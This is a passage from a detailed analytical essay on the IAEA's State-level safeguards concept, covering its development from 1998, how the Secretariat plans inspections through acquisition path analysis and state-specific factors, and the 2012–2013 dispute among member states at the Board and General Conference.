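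Joyner gives these resolutions no weight in treaty interpretation. He cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in the whaling dispute between Australia and Japan as confirmation that a body like the Board cannot interpret a treaty on behalf of its parties. The judgment supports him less than he suggests. The Court declined to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as an agreed interpretation when Japan had not supported them, but it also said that resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimously may be relevant to interpreting the treaty. The Board adopted its North Korean resolution without a vote, as did the General Conference, where every member has a seat, with its resolution on South Africa.

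The later decisions may also carry different weight for different states. A government that concluded its agreement after 1993 could know how the agency read paragraph 2 when it signed the same words. The decisions prove much less for a government that signed in the 1970s and objected in the 1990s. This is awkward for a system that is supposed to treat all comprehensive agreements alike, but it follows from each one being a separate treaty.

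The Secretariat's tone changed over these years. In its 2013 report, it told the Board without qualification that comprehensive agreements give the agency the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness. The report's footnotes cite, among other authorities, the March 1995 meeting at which the Board said that the safeguards system should be designed to verify both. The report does not mention the chairman's statement at that meeting, recorded by Rosenthal and colleagues, that the Board was not yet deciding on any of the specific measures or on their legal basis.

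## How the State-level concept grew, 1998 to 2011

The Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access and more information to handle in states that had one, but they still had to carry out all the routine checks at declared plants. Doing everything under both sets of measures would have been expensive. In November 1997 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts that advises the Director General, urged the Secretariat to make combining the two sets a priority. The panel's advice, which Mayhew quotes, asked for proposals covering both types of plant and the "State-as-a-whole", including "far-reaching changes" in how the agency worked.

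In 1998 member states, through the General Conference, asked the Secretariat to continue developing an integrated and cost-effective system, and in 1999 they asked it to work faster. The Secretariat's case that states encouraged what it did begins with these requests. But the states were asking for integrated safeguards, and the State-level concept, which came out of that work some years later, went further.

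### Fewer inspections in return for wider access

Since the late 1980s inspectors had followed the Safeguards Criteria, uniform rules that set which inspections each type of plant receives and how often. The IAEA explained in 2013 that the criteria are based on the assumption that a state might already have everything else it needs to make a nuclear explosive. Spent reactor fuel, for instance, can't be used in a bomb until someone separates its plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Under the criteria, inspectors check the fuel as if the state might have a hidden reprocessing plant. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that if the agency is satisfied that there is no such plant, it can check the fuel less often.

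Integrated safeguards depend on the "broader conclusion", the agency's yearly finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The agency first reached this conclusion for two states for 1999 and for seven states for 2000. A state with this conclusion could move to a State-level approach, an internal plan that the Secretariat writes for that state alone.

The Secretariat put the first plan into effect in 2001, for Australia. It was still drafting the general framework and had not yet asked the Board to act on it. The Director General had, however, sent the Board two reports on the subject in 2000.

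The framework, numbered GOV/2002/8, reached the Board in March 2002. On its web page about the meeting, the IAEA describes three years of work by the Secretariat, member states (mainly through their technical support programmes), SAGSI and a separate group of outside experts. The IAEA calls the framework a "living" approach, open to adjustment, and says it is not a new safeguards system. It promises tailor-made plans only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

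The Board took note of the framework and asked the Director General to proceed, but the agency has described this in different ways. The web page calls it "approval", and an IAEA article from the same year says that the Board "endorsed" the new approach. The IAEA's Annual Report for 2002 is more careful. It says that the Board "approved" a number of safeguards agreements and protocols and "considered" the work on the framework. The difference looks deliberate because both verbs appear in the same sentence.

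In September 2002 the General Conference welcomed the framework and asked the Secretariat to put integrated safeguards into effect "on a priority basis". It also recognized that the agency would develop or refine elements of the framework as it gained experience. This is the clearest mandate in the record, and states probably gave it readily. Integrated safeguards offered cooperative states fewer routine inspections, and Director General Mohamed ElBaradei had told the Board that he aimed to keep the change cost-neutral in the long term. But the mandate concerned states that had accepted a protocol and received the broader conclusion. A state without a protocol could support it believing that its own safeguards would not change.

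### A yardstick becomes a way of planning

The State-level concept began as a way for the Secretariat to evaluate its own effectiveness. The Secretariat had always done this plant by plant, by checking whether inspectors had met the targets in the Safeguards Criteria. Under integrated safeguards, it was also looking for undeclared material anywhere in a state, but the criteria gave it no way to measure how well it did this. Bytchkov and Carlson trace the concept to this gap. By the end of 2004, the Department of Safeguards had adopted the concept for both evaluating and carrying out safeguards.

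The Board first encountered the term in paragraph 68 of the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2004, dated May 2005. The Secretariat writes this long report every year, and only member states receive it. In that paragraph, the Secretariat reported that the department was already applying the concept in states under integrated safeguards and had decided to extend it to all other states with comprehensive agreements.

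Two months later the Secretariat announced the same thing publicly, in one paragraph of a fairly short report to the General Conference, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005). The report called the adoption of the concept "an important development" and repeated that the concept would extend to every state with a comprehensive agreement. It also said that the new approach would take account of how far a state cooperated with the agency, a factor whose objectivity critics later questioned.

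The paragraph is easier to interpret beside another in the same report, on small quantities protocols, which suspend most inspection procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. The Secretariat had decided that these protocols were a weakness, and in June 2005 the Director General gave the Board two options for dealing with them. The Board debated the options, asked for more information and decided later that year. So within a few months the Secretariat asked the Board to decide on changes to the protocols but only informed it of the State-level concept. Presumably this was because a small quantities protocol is a legal text that a state has signed, while the Secretariat saw the concept as a working method.

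The implementation report for 2005 set out objectives for a state as a whole, including the detection of undeclared material. It already drew the distinction between right and tools that Rockwood later relied on, so the objectives also applied in states without a protocol. Later reports repeated the objectives deep in the text, in paragraphs 98 to 103 of the report issued in 2007 and paragraphs 108 to 111 of the next one.

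Member states returned to the subject in September 2007, in the General Conference's yearly safeguards resolution, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2007). The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) quotes the resolution's reference to "further effectiveness and efficiency when a State level perspective is used". This wording gives the concept some encouragement, but the word "perspective" commits states to rather little, and the quoted words don't specify which states the agency should apply it to.

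The last extension of the concept on paper came in the implementation report for 2009. Earlier reports had referred to all states with comprehensive agreements. Bytchkov and Cooley point out in *IAEA Safeguards System* that, from this report on, the concept was applicable to all states with safeguards agreements of any type. This added India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia.

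Practice lagged far behind the concept. Through the 2000s the Secretariat worked on new additional protocols and on reaching the broader conclusion for more states, and it wrote State-level approaches only for states that had that conclusion. Even in those states, most of what inspectors did at declared plants still followed a somewhat relaxed version of the Safeguards Criteria. A diplomat from a country without an additional protocol could have read every report and seen no change in how inspectors worked in that country.

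### A welcome and a speech in 2010

In May 2010 the parties to the NPT held their five-yearly review conference. Its final document welcomed the agency's work on "State-level integrated safeguards approaches", which it described as resulting in "an information-driven system of verification". Defenders of the concept can fairly point out that Russia and Iran both attended.

The welcome is weaker support than it looks. It appears in the document's review of the past five years, which the conference's president issued on his own responsibility, not in the conclusions that the parties agreed. The conference also had no authority over the agency, whose membership is different. The phrase joins "State-level" to "integrated safeguards", so a government could read it as praise for the 2002 arrangement. *Verification implications of the 2010 NPT review* (2018) describes the conference's results on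 strengthening safeguards as mixed, and opinion as split over whether the protocol should be compulsory.

Inside the Secretariat, planning moved faster. The foreword to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013* says the Department of Safeguards finished a long-term strategic plan in August 2010, with an approach "based on an evolution of the State-level concept". One aim of the agency's Medium Term Strategy for 2012 to 2017 was to have State-level approaches for all states with comprehensive agreements.

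Herman Nackaerts, the new head of the department, explained the change in November at a safeguards symposium in Vienna. In his speech, which the IAEA published as *Statement at Symposium on International Safeguards*, he called the existing approach "narrow, prescriptive, criteria-driven, and focused at the facility level". He wanted one that was customized, focused on the state and guided by objectives. The agency would adjust its safeguards in a state as its information about that state changed.

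To prevent misunderstanding, Nackaerts said that the department was not proposing a different safeguards system and that all states would remain subject to the same rules under the agreements they had signed. But he also spoke of "this new approach" and "our new conceptual approach". Mayhew, who interviewed diplomats from the time, thinks Nackaerts probably meant to raise awareness of the concept and accidentally persuaded member states that an old practice was new.

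That explanation seems too generous, because one passage of the speech did contain something new. Nackaerts said that the agency was "not necessarily seeking new powers" but had to make full use of the authority it already had. He then asked whether it was doing so under comprehensive agreements, especially in states without a protocol, and said he would like to explore this further. In 1995 the Secretariat had warned the Board against reading more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied. Nackaerts did not contradict that warning, since making full use of existing authority is different from adding to it. But someone has to decide how far the existing authority extends. He was proposing that his department look into it, which gave governments that had declined the protocol good reason to pay attention.

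### One idea under several names

By 2010 delegations had to keep track of at least four terms. Before 2004, officials used "State-level approach" for both the general idea and the plan for a single country, and often interchangeably with "integrated safeguards". A 2001 press release about Australia combined the two terms as a "State-level integrated safeguards approach". The term "State-level concept" was meant to reduce the confusion by giving the general idea its own name, but many people kept mixing the terms.

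Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, complained in *Intel Inside* (2012) that only "cognoscenti" understood how the State-level concept differed from the State-level approach. Hibbs himself wrote that "information-driven safeguards" came before "integrated safeguards", but SAGSI was using "integrated safeguards" in 1997, and Mayhew traces "information-driven safeguards" only to 2001. Diplomats new to Vienna would have found the terms even harder to follow. People present at a Board meeting in 2013 told Mayhew that one senior Secretariat official said integrated safeguards and the State-level concept were different and another said they were the same.

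Integrated safeguards and the developed State-level concept planned inspections differently. *ESARDA Contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept* describes the change as a move from "bottom-up" plans, which start from the facilities, to "top-down" plans, which start from the state. Under integrated safeguards, the agency took the standard list of inspections for each plant and shortened it where it could. Under the developed State-level concept, it would first ask how a particular state might obtain material for a weapon, then choose its inspections to match. The difference mattered because anyone who treated the two terms as synonyms would also conclude that the 2002 mandate covered both.

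The term "information-driven safeguards" caused a different problem. John Carlson, the Australian safeguards official who later wrote with Bytchkov, told Mayhew that SAGSI had discussed it as an alternative to "risk-informed". Engineers routinely use "risk-informed" in nuclear safety, but the panel feared that in safeguards it would suggest subjective judgements about countries. "Information-driven" was meant as a neutral term for working out what information the agency needed to detect undeclared activities and then collecting it. ElBaradei used the term in a speech in October 2001, a month after the General Conference had welcomed safeguards conclusions based on all the information available to the agency.

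Most of that information came from states' own declarations and from inspections, but critics suspected that whoever supplied the information would control how safeguards were applied. Russian diplomats began calling the approach "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador repeated the phrase. The suspicion had some basis. According to Mayhew, the Board relied largely on US intelligence when it found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2011.

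After 2011 the term disappeared from IAEA documents. The agency now uses the term "safeguards-relevant information", which it defines with some care. But it kept the practice, and in 2014 it told the Board that it would continue to use the same types of information, including information from third parties. Dropping the old term removed something that was easy to criticize, but did not settle how far to trust one government's intelligence about another.

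### Announced, but hardly explained

Rockwood regards the concept as "the next logical step in the evolution of safeguards", and the record supports this view. States asked for integrated safeguards four times between 1998 and 2002, counting the Board's request. The Secretariat announced the wider concept to the Board and then to the public in 2005, and it reported on the subject every year afterwards. According to Mayhew, no state seriously challenged any of it until June 2012. If the Secretariat had been trying to hide the change, it would not have put it in a public report to all the IAEA's members.

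Hibbs saw specialists "quietly changing the architecture" of safeguards while many member states were "out of the loop". Mayhew, who is friendlier to the Secretariat, explains how that could happen even though everything was in print. Many missions in Vienna are small, so one diplomat may cover many subjects. Governments also rotate their diplomats, often sending people who know little about the agency. The implementation report is long and technical, and much of the detailed writing from 2010 to 2012 appeared in papers for professional societies of safeguards experts, which few diplomats would read.

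The small-missions argument does not excuse Russia, which has a seat on the Board and plenty of nuclear specialists, and even a small mission could have read one paragraph in 2005. The better complaint is that the paragraph contained little information. Bytchkov and Carlson, who support the concept, say that before 2013 there was no comprehensive description of it, only a very brief outline in the reports for 2004 and 2005. A delegation could learn that the concept would be applied to its country, but not what inspectors would do differently. In 2020, Bytchkov and Jill Cooley, who helped develop integrated safeguards as a senior IAEA official, advised the Secretariat to report on such work as it develops instead of presenting it as a "fait accompli".

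The charge of secrecy is wrong, but states had encouraged only part of the concept. Their requests up to 2002 covered integrated safeguards. For the extension to states without a protocol, the Secretariat could cite a phrase from 2007, a welcome from another body and seven years without a serious challenge. The lack of challenge is weak evidence of support, because inspections had not yet changed in most of the states concerned.

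## How a State-level approach is drawn up

In August 2013 the Director General sent the Board an 11-page report on the concept. A supplement of about 60 pages followed a year later. Together they describe how the Secretariat plans safeguards for a single state, in enough detail to show which decisions the agreements leave to the Secretariat.

### The Safeguards Criteria

The IAEA's 2014 supplement gives the two sets of numbers behind the Safeguards Criteria, the older rules for inspecting each type of plant.

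Timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity. The goal was one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. Detection probabilities set how likely inspections should be to detect a diversion. The Secretariat chose 90, 50 or 20 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The timeliness goals influenced how often inspectors visited, and the detection probabilities influenced how much they did on each visit.

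Secretariat staff had worked out these criteria in the 1980s by studying how someone might divert material from each type of plant and how long it would take to make that material usable in a weapon. So the analysis of paths to a bomb is older than the State-level concept. But the criteria listed only the checks, not what each was meant to detect, and the IAEA concedes that its inspectors came to concentrate on completing the list.

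Under the list, two states with the same kind of reactor and the same fuel could expect much the same inspections, so unequal treatment was fairly easy to spot. The agency mentions this advantage less often.

### From objectives to acquisition paths

Under the newer procedure, the Secretariat pursues the same three "generic objectives" for every state with a comprehensive agreement. It formulated them itself, with paragraphs 2 and 28 of INFCIRC/153 in mind:

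- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared facilities, or at other places that customarily use such material
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at those places
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

Each state with a safeguards agreement has a state evaluation group, a team of Secretariat specialists under a country officer, which then applies these objectives to that state. The group begins with acquisition path analysis, in which it tries to identify every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a nuclear explosive. It does not study how the state would build a weapon, and according to the IAEA it does not judge whether the state intends to.

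Almost any country could make plutonium eventually, so "plausible" needs a limit. Bytchkov and Cooley report that the Secretariat counts a path as plausible if the state could acquire a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. Neither of the two reports to the Board mentions the five-year limit, although it determines which paths the group considers.

The IAEA's example is a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. One plausible path is to divert spent fuel from the reactor and recover the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. The group turns each step of a path into a "technical objective", something for the agency to detect. One objective here is to detect undeclared work related to reprocessing. To pursue it, inspectors could take environmental samples at the state's research institutions, or analysts in Vienna could study what is known about its research.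 Inspectors could also use "complementary access", short-notice visits that require an Additional Protocol. The example doesn't mention this requirement, which might have alarmed a diplomat from a state without a protocol. In a similar example in the 2014 supplement, the Secretariat added "if applicable".

A slightly larger nuclear programme allows more complicated paths. The IAEA describes a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. The path has four steps and so four technical objectives. Inspectors already visit the places where two of the steps would happen, but they would have to find the secret sites used for the other two. The state has to complete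 all four steps, so the agency can concentrate on those it has the best chance of detecting.

For states with other kinds of agreement, the analysis covers only the listed items or the facilities that the agency has selected, and the Secretariat calls it diversion path analysis. In Russia, the agency's single generic objective is to detect whether material has been withdrawn from the selected facilities in a way the agreement doesn't allow. The analysis would not cover a secret Russian reprocessing plant, because Russia has never promised not to have one.

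### Ranking, measures and the yearly plan

The group next ranks its technical objectives. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA lists four considerations: the state's technical ability to follow a given path, how close the material is to use in a weapon, how effectively the agency can address the objective, and how many paths the objective covers. For example, secret reprocessing is a step in every path that extracts plutonium from irradiated fuel or targets, so the objective of detecting it can cover several paths.

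The supplement gives no weights for these considerations, and one of them, the agency's chance of detection, is ambiguous. If that chance is low, a group might give the objective a low priority to avoid wasting effort, or a high one because safeguards are weak there.

For each objective, the group tries to identify more than one suitable measure so that it can compare costs and switch between them. Every measure must come from the state's agreement or its protocol. The Secretariat says it will change only how often and how intensively it uses these measures, within the flexibility the agreement allows.

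The Secretariat has considerable flexibility in deciding how much routine inspection is enough, within limits set by INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Paragraph 80 sets a ceiling, which for each reactor is a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days. The IAEA notes that for certain types of facility the ceiling is often much higher than the inspection effort the agency needs.

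The group puts its choices into an annual implementation plan, a schedule of work for inspectors in the field and analysts in Vienna. It can revise the plan during the year if new information conflicts with what the state has declared. For example, a satellite image might show a building that is missing from the state's map of a nuclear site, or a scientific article might describe experiments with nuclear material that the state never reported. The IAEA would then ask the state for an explanation and, if necessary, add inspections. The IAEA says its staff must document the reasons for any change to the plan.

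Afterwards the Secretariat evaluates whether the plan met the objectives, whether inspectors carried it out, and whether they did so well enough. It can still measure performance numerically at declared plants, because it continues to express its targets there as a probability of detection within a given time. For undeclared activities, according to the IAEA, the State-level approach specifies the level of effort "in more general terms". Success is therefore hardest to measure in detecting undeclared activities, the objective that most clearly distinguishes the new procedure from the old one. Several years later, Bytchkov and Cooley were still recommending a technical procedure for setting performance targets.

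At the end of the year, the Secretariat draws a safeguards conclusion. The group writes a state evaluation report, a director approves it, and an internal committee reviews it and makes a recommendation to the Director General, who reports to the Board. The conclusion is favourable if the Secretariat has done enough work, has dealt with every anomaly, and has found nothing that "in its judgement, would constitute a safeguards concern". In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in states' accounting reports, and third parties supplied a very small part of its information.

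### The six State-specific factors

At several points the group also considers six characteristics of the state, which the IAEA calls State-specific factors. The IAEA says that its list of these factors is exhaustive and that political considerations play no part in it. The table shows where each factor enters the planning and which paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 support it.

| Factor | Where the group uses it | Related paragraphs |
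|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement, and the agency's conclusion about the state | Objectives, measures, yearly plan, inspections, evaluation | The agreement as a whole |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Path analysis, setting and ranking of technical objectives | 2, 6, 81(a), 81(c), 81(d) |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Inspections, evaluation | 7, 32, 55, 81(b) |
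| The agency's ability to use certain measures in the state | Measures, yearly plan | 6, 81(e) |
| Cooperation between the state and the agency | Yearly plan, inspections | 3, partly 81(b) |
| The agency's experience in the state | Measures, yearly plan, inspections, evaluation | Partly 81(b) |

Paragraph 81 is the most useful of these for the Secretariat, because it shows that governments agreed in 1971 to let inspectors treat states differently. It lists the criteria for deciding the number, intensity, duration, timing and mode of routine inspections at a facility: the form of the nuclear material, the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle, its nuclear dealings with other states, and technical developments in safeguards.

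The factor on accounting systems comes almost directly from this list. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Jill Cooley and Bruce Moran of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee explain that a capable national authority can save the agency money through joint inspections, joint training and shared equipment. But it cannot replace the agency's own checks, because it is normally part of the government and inspectors have to assume that it would help to conceal a diversion.

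The IAEA cites paragraph 81(c) for the fuel-cycle factor. That paragraph mentions the "number and type of facilities containing nuclear material subject to safeguards". The factor goes beyond this to cover research and the state's ability to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Secretariat has to rely on its wider reading of paragraph 2 to consider these.

Technical developments, the last item in paragraph 81, correspond roughly to the agency's ability to use certain measures, mainly unannounced inspections and remote monitoring. In remote monitoring, cameras and radiation detectors send their data to Vienna. At the end of 2013 the agency had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities in 22 states. This factor leaves little room for opinion, because whether a measure works in a given country is a question of fact.

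Paragraph 81 only partly covers a state's cooperation, mentioning how promptly the state submits its reports. The IAEA also considers visas for inspectors, access to sites and the state's response to questions, relying on the general duty to cooperate in paragraph 3. The supplement cites no paragraph for considering the IAEA's own experience in a state. Some of that experience is mundane, such as power cuts or cloudy water in a spent fuel pond. The number of unresolved anomalies is more sensitive, though paragraph 81(b) does allow the IAEA to consider how well a state's reports match the IAEA's findings.

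The Secretariat therefore has a good textual basis for two or three of the factors and a weaker one for the others. Paragraph 81 concerns routine inspections at a facility, but the Secretariat uses the factors to plan and evaluate all its work on a state. This wider use hardly matters for desk work in Vienna, since reading and analysis impose nothing on the state. It matters more when a factor leads to extra inspections, but paragraph 81 also applies most directly to those.

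Cooley and Moran considered scoring the factors and decided that the general characteristics behind them "cannot be meaningfully quantified". They propose grading particular practices instead, on a scale from those worth recommending to other states down to those that make safeguards less effective. They advise against combining the grades into an overall score, because the weights would have to differ from state to state, and culture and politics would influence them. Some weighting is still needed, however. If a state's reports keep arriving late, someone has to decide how many extra days of inspection that justifies.

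Cooperation can indirectly influence the whole plan, so their further claim that poor cooperation changes only the amount of work, and not the paths, the objectives or their priorities, seems too simple. They write that a number of states with protocols have no broader conclusion because the agency found serious deficiencies in their cooperation. The agency's conclusion about a state is one of the six factors, and it affects the priorities.

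### What a protocol and the broader conclusion change

Inspections at declared plants change least in states without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA says the yearly plan for such a state has to cover every technical objective on every plausible path, and that the Safeguards Criteria remain the main basis for inspections at declared plants. It did not expect the amount of inspection there to change from year to year, though in 2014 it said it might introduce "some flexibility". To look for undeclared activities, it evaluates the information it has, asks the state for clarification and uses the measures in the comprehensive agreement, including special inspections.

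If the state has a protocol but not the broader conclusion, the same rules apply at declared plants. The agency can also use the wider access and information that the protocol provides, and it puts a good deal of work into reaching the broader conclusion for the first time.

Once it has reached that conclusion, the group no longer has to cover every objective each year. It selects some paths and objectives and bases the inspections at declared plants on their priority. The criteria no longer determine how much inspection is done, but inspectors still use parts of them as guidance for particular checks, such as verifying a reactor's yearly inventory.

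In Rockwood's example, if the agency can assure itself that a state has no undeclared reprocessing, it can reduce inspections at a power reactor using low-enriched uranium from four a year to one. Four visits match the three-month goal for detecting missing spent fuel. A state that first had to build a reprocessing plant would need longer, so a yearly visit should still reveal missing fuel in time, provided the agency is right that there is no secret plant.

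The Secretariat thus has the most discretion in states that have accepted the most verification. It also spends relatively little on them for the amount of nuclear material they hold. The IAEA reported in 2014 that the 53 states then under integrated safeguards held 75 percent of all safeguarded nuclear material but accounted for only about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol held 2 percent of the material and accounted for more than 20 percent of the budget. The 55 included Iran, where inspectors were unusually busy, so the comparison exaggerates how much a protocol alone saves.

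### A formal model from Jülich

The Secretariat describes path analysis to the Board in words and diagrams. A group at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, has turned it into a computation. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) divides the work into network modelling, network analysis and strategic assessment, and tests the method on a hypothetical state described in a spreadsheet.

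The network is a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015), which several of the Jülich group worked on, compares it to a route planner. Each point, or node, is a form of nuclear material, such as spent fuel or separated plutonium. Each arrow, or edge, is a process that turns one form into another. A state might complete a step by diverting material from a declared plant, misusing the plant, building a secret one or importing material without declaring it, and the model treats these as different types of edge.

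The Jülich model assigns a measure of attractiveness to each edge in its graph, much as a route planner assigns a distance to each street. Allen and colleagues describe this measure as a technical assessment of difficulty, time and cost. A program then finds all the plausible routes to weapons-usable material and ranks them.

This has advantages over a discussion among experts. The program won't omit a path that the network contains, and it gives two states with identical inputs identical rankings. Niemeyer and colleagues call the results comprehensive and non-discriminatory. But the inputs still come partly from experts, and Allen and colleagues accept that analysts need expert judgement where they have no data. The calculation would not correct a biased estimate of a state's engineering skills, and might make it look more objective.

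The last step is to model inspection as a game. The state can comply with its agreement or try one of the paths, and the agency chooses how to distribute its effort. If inspectors always concentrated on the most attractive path, a state that wanted to cheat would take the next one. The solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

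Such a calculation requires the analyst to estimate how much a government wants a weapon and how much it fears exposure. Suppose, for example, that complying is worth 0 to a state, an undetected violation is worth 1, and getting caught is worth −4. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is 20 percent. If getting caught is worth only −1, inspectors need a detection probability of 50 percent to achieve the same deterrence. The Secretariat says its path analysis avoids judgements about intention, and its reports to the Board don't describe planning inspections as a game.

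### Ten inspection days

An invented example, much simpler than either procedure, shows how these judgements affect inspections. A state has three plausible paths: diverting spent fuel from a power reactor (path A), secretly irradiating uranium in a research reactor (path B), and building a secret enrichment plant (path C). The evaluation group weights them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and divides ten inspection days proportionally.

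| What the group decides | Days on A | Days on B | Days on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of B raised to 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Original weights, but C no longer plausible | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Original weights, days in proportion to their squares | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the group has concluded that the research reactor could produce plutonium faster than it had thought. The weights now add up to 1.3, so path A gets 10 × 0.6 / 1.3, or about 4.6 days. Inspectors spend less time on the power reactor's fuel even though the group's assessment of that fuel hasn't changed.

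The third row depends on the five-year limit. If the group revises its estimate for building the enrichment plant from four years to six, path C drops out and its day goes to the other two. Such estimates are very uncertain, and here a two-year difference decides whether the agency plans for the path.

In the last row, the group keeps its assessment of every path but gives the top priority more weight. It has to make some choice like this because a ranking doesn't determine how many days each objective should get.

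The table doesn't show every choice open to the group. The group might cover path C with satellite images and trade data, so that no inspectors would visit the state for that path. It might add days because the state's reports were late or an anomaly came up in June. It could also double the total to 20 days, since the ceiling for the power reactor alone is 50. At the end of the year, the Secretariat decides whether the work was sufficient and whether any remaining anomaly is a concern. If it withholds the broader conclusion, the state goes back to inspections based mainly on the criteria, with every path covered every year.

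The text of the state's agreement and protocol stays the same throughout. Using judgement is not in itself improper, because when an agreement sets a minimum and a maximum, somebody has to choose a number between them. The Safeguards Criteria also contained judgements, such as the three-month goal for spent fuel and the 90 percent detection probability. But the Secretariat made those judgements once for all states, while an evaluation group makes its own for one state and can revise them each year.

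Comparing the results is also harder than it was under the criteria. Two states with identical reactors may now get different inspections for good technical reasons, so a difference alone no longer suggests unfairness. Judging whether it is fair would require seeing the paths and priorities behind it. The IAEA says that it discusses relevant parts of an approach with the state concerned and that internal committees review every new approach. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the approach document is not available even to that state. They recommend standard methods for estimating what a state can do and how long it would take, and they want the Secretariat to compare its approaches for consistency.

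## The charge that the Secretariat acted without approval, 2012 to 2013

Governments received most of this detail about State-level approaches only in 2013 and 2014. They had begun to quarrel over the concept at the Board's June 2012 meeting, and part of the quarrel was about how little the Secretariat had told them.

### From the boardroom to the General Conference

The Board normally discusses the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report at its June meeting. In 2012, according to Mayhew, some members used that discussion to say that they could not tell the State-level concept from integrated safeguards, or tell where the Secretariat was already applying it. Russia's criticism went further and left some of those present in "profound shock", Hibbs reported in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012). The Board meets in private, so accounts of what Russia said come mostly from people who were in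 the room. Hibbs also heard of warnings that the agency's plans threatened the future of safeguards. After about three dozen conversations and interviews, he still could not say exactly what Russia objected to, partly because the Russian government had declined since September to discuss it with him.

In September 2012, the General Conference negotiated its yearly safeguards resolution in the Committee of the Whole, which is open to every member state. The chairman refused to send the draft to a working group because he wanted the discussion on the record. The IAEA publishes these records, so the dispute is easier to follow from this point. They summarize speeches in the third person, so a phrase quoted from them may be the note-taker's wording and not the diplomat's.

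The Conference had failed to adopt any safeguards resolution in 2011, and several delegations wanted to start again from the 2010 text. Austria instead introduced a new draft on behalf of the European Union and other sponsors, with several paragraphs on the State-level concept. Egypt complained that the sponsors had held two rounds of consultations and then ignored almost everything they heard. In its opening position, recorded in the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2012), Russia wanted an explanation of what "the State-level concept" meant, a list of the State-specific factors for the Board, and a requirement that the Board approve changes to the safeguards system. Brazil also asked what the term meant, and suggested that the Secretariat write a paper for the Board on how the concept had evolved.

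That evening the committee reached a paragraph about keeping member states informed of the concept's "further evolution". According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2012), Russia, Syria and Iran wanted to delete it, and Nigeria wanted to delete or reword it. Iran thought the concept could politicize safeguards. Russia said the Secretariat was developing State-level approaches "behind closed doors" and that they might bring political and subjective considerations into a technical exercise. Brazil was willing to keep the paragraph if it referred to the concept's "conceptualization", and Argentina preferred "development". Both words implied that the concept was unfinished, whereas "further evolution" implied that it already existed and members had accepted it.

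Canada, Australia, Italy, the United States and the United Kingdom defended the Secretariat. Canada said that seven years under a State-level approach had brought welcome gains in efficiency, and Australia had been under one for more than ten years. The American delegate called the concept "not new or radical" and said that the Secretariat had kept members informed.

Mayhew also writes that Russia accused the Secretariat of a "selective approach" to the Conference's resolutions. In the record, Russia raised this as a question, and about a different paragraph, which dealt with information on nuclear trade.

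By the Friday, the sponsors had replaced the disputed passages with wording closer to that of 2010. Russia was satisfied, urged the committee to recommend the draft and complained that the committee was wasting time. Iran refused. It remained firmly opposed to State-level approaches and wanted the General Conference, not the 35-member Board, to decide how to strengthen safeguards. The IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2012) shows that the discussion ended without a consensus. The Conference adopted a safeguards resolution anyway, GC(56)/RES/13, which asked the Director General to report to the Board on the concept and how it was developing.

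### The report of August 2013 and its reception

Yukiya Amano, the Director General, sent the Board his 11-page report the following August and recommended only that the Board take note of it. A footnote limited the report to states with comprehensive agreements. Earlier implementation reports had extended the concept to states with any type of agreement, so Russia and India, which had other types, still had no account of what the concept would mean for them.

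In September the Board took note of the report and of Amano's statement that he would produce a supplementary document in consultation with member states. Rockwood writes that many governors supported the report but that the concept was "far from an unqualified success". Mayhew, who interviewed people who had been present, calls the reaction vitriolic. Some diplomats said they had never seen terms such as "State-specific factors", while others treated them as long-standing practice. Some also believed that the Secretariat had consulted only some governments about the concept.

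The General Conference met the following week and considered a draft resolution encouraging the agency to apply State-level approaches to all states. Switzerland thought this premature before the supplementary document had appeared. Argentina said that such approaches were only for states under integrated safeguards, and Iran said that the concept had to be fully developed and then approved by the Board before anyone applied it. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2013), Saudi Arabia asked whether merely taking note of a document counted as a Board decision that members should support and carry out. Austria, which had introduced the draft, answered that the paragraph in question covered only formal decisions, without saying clearly whether taking note was one.

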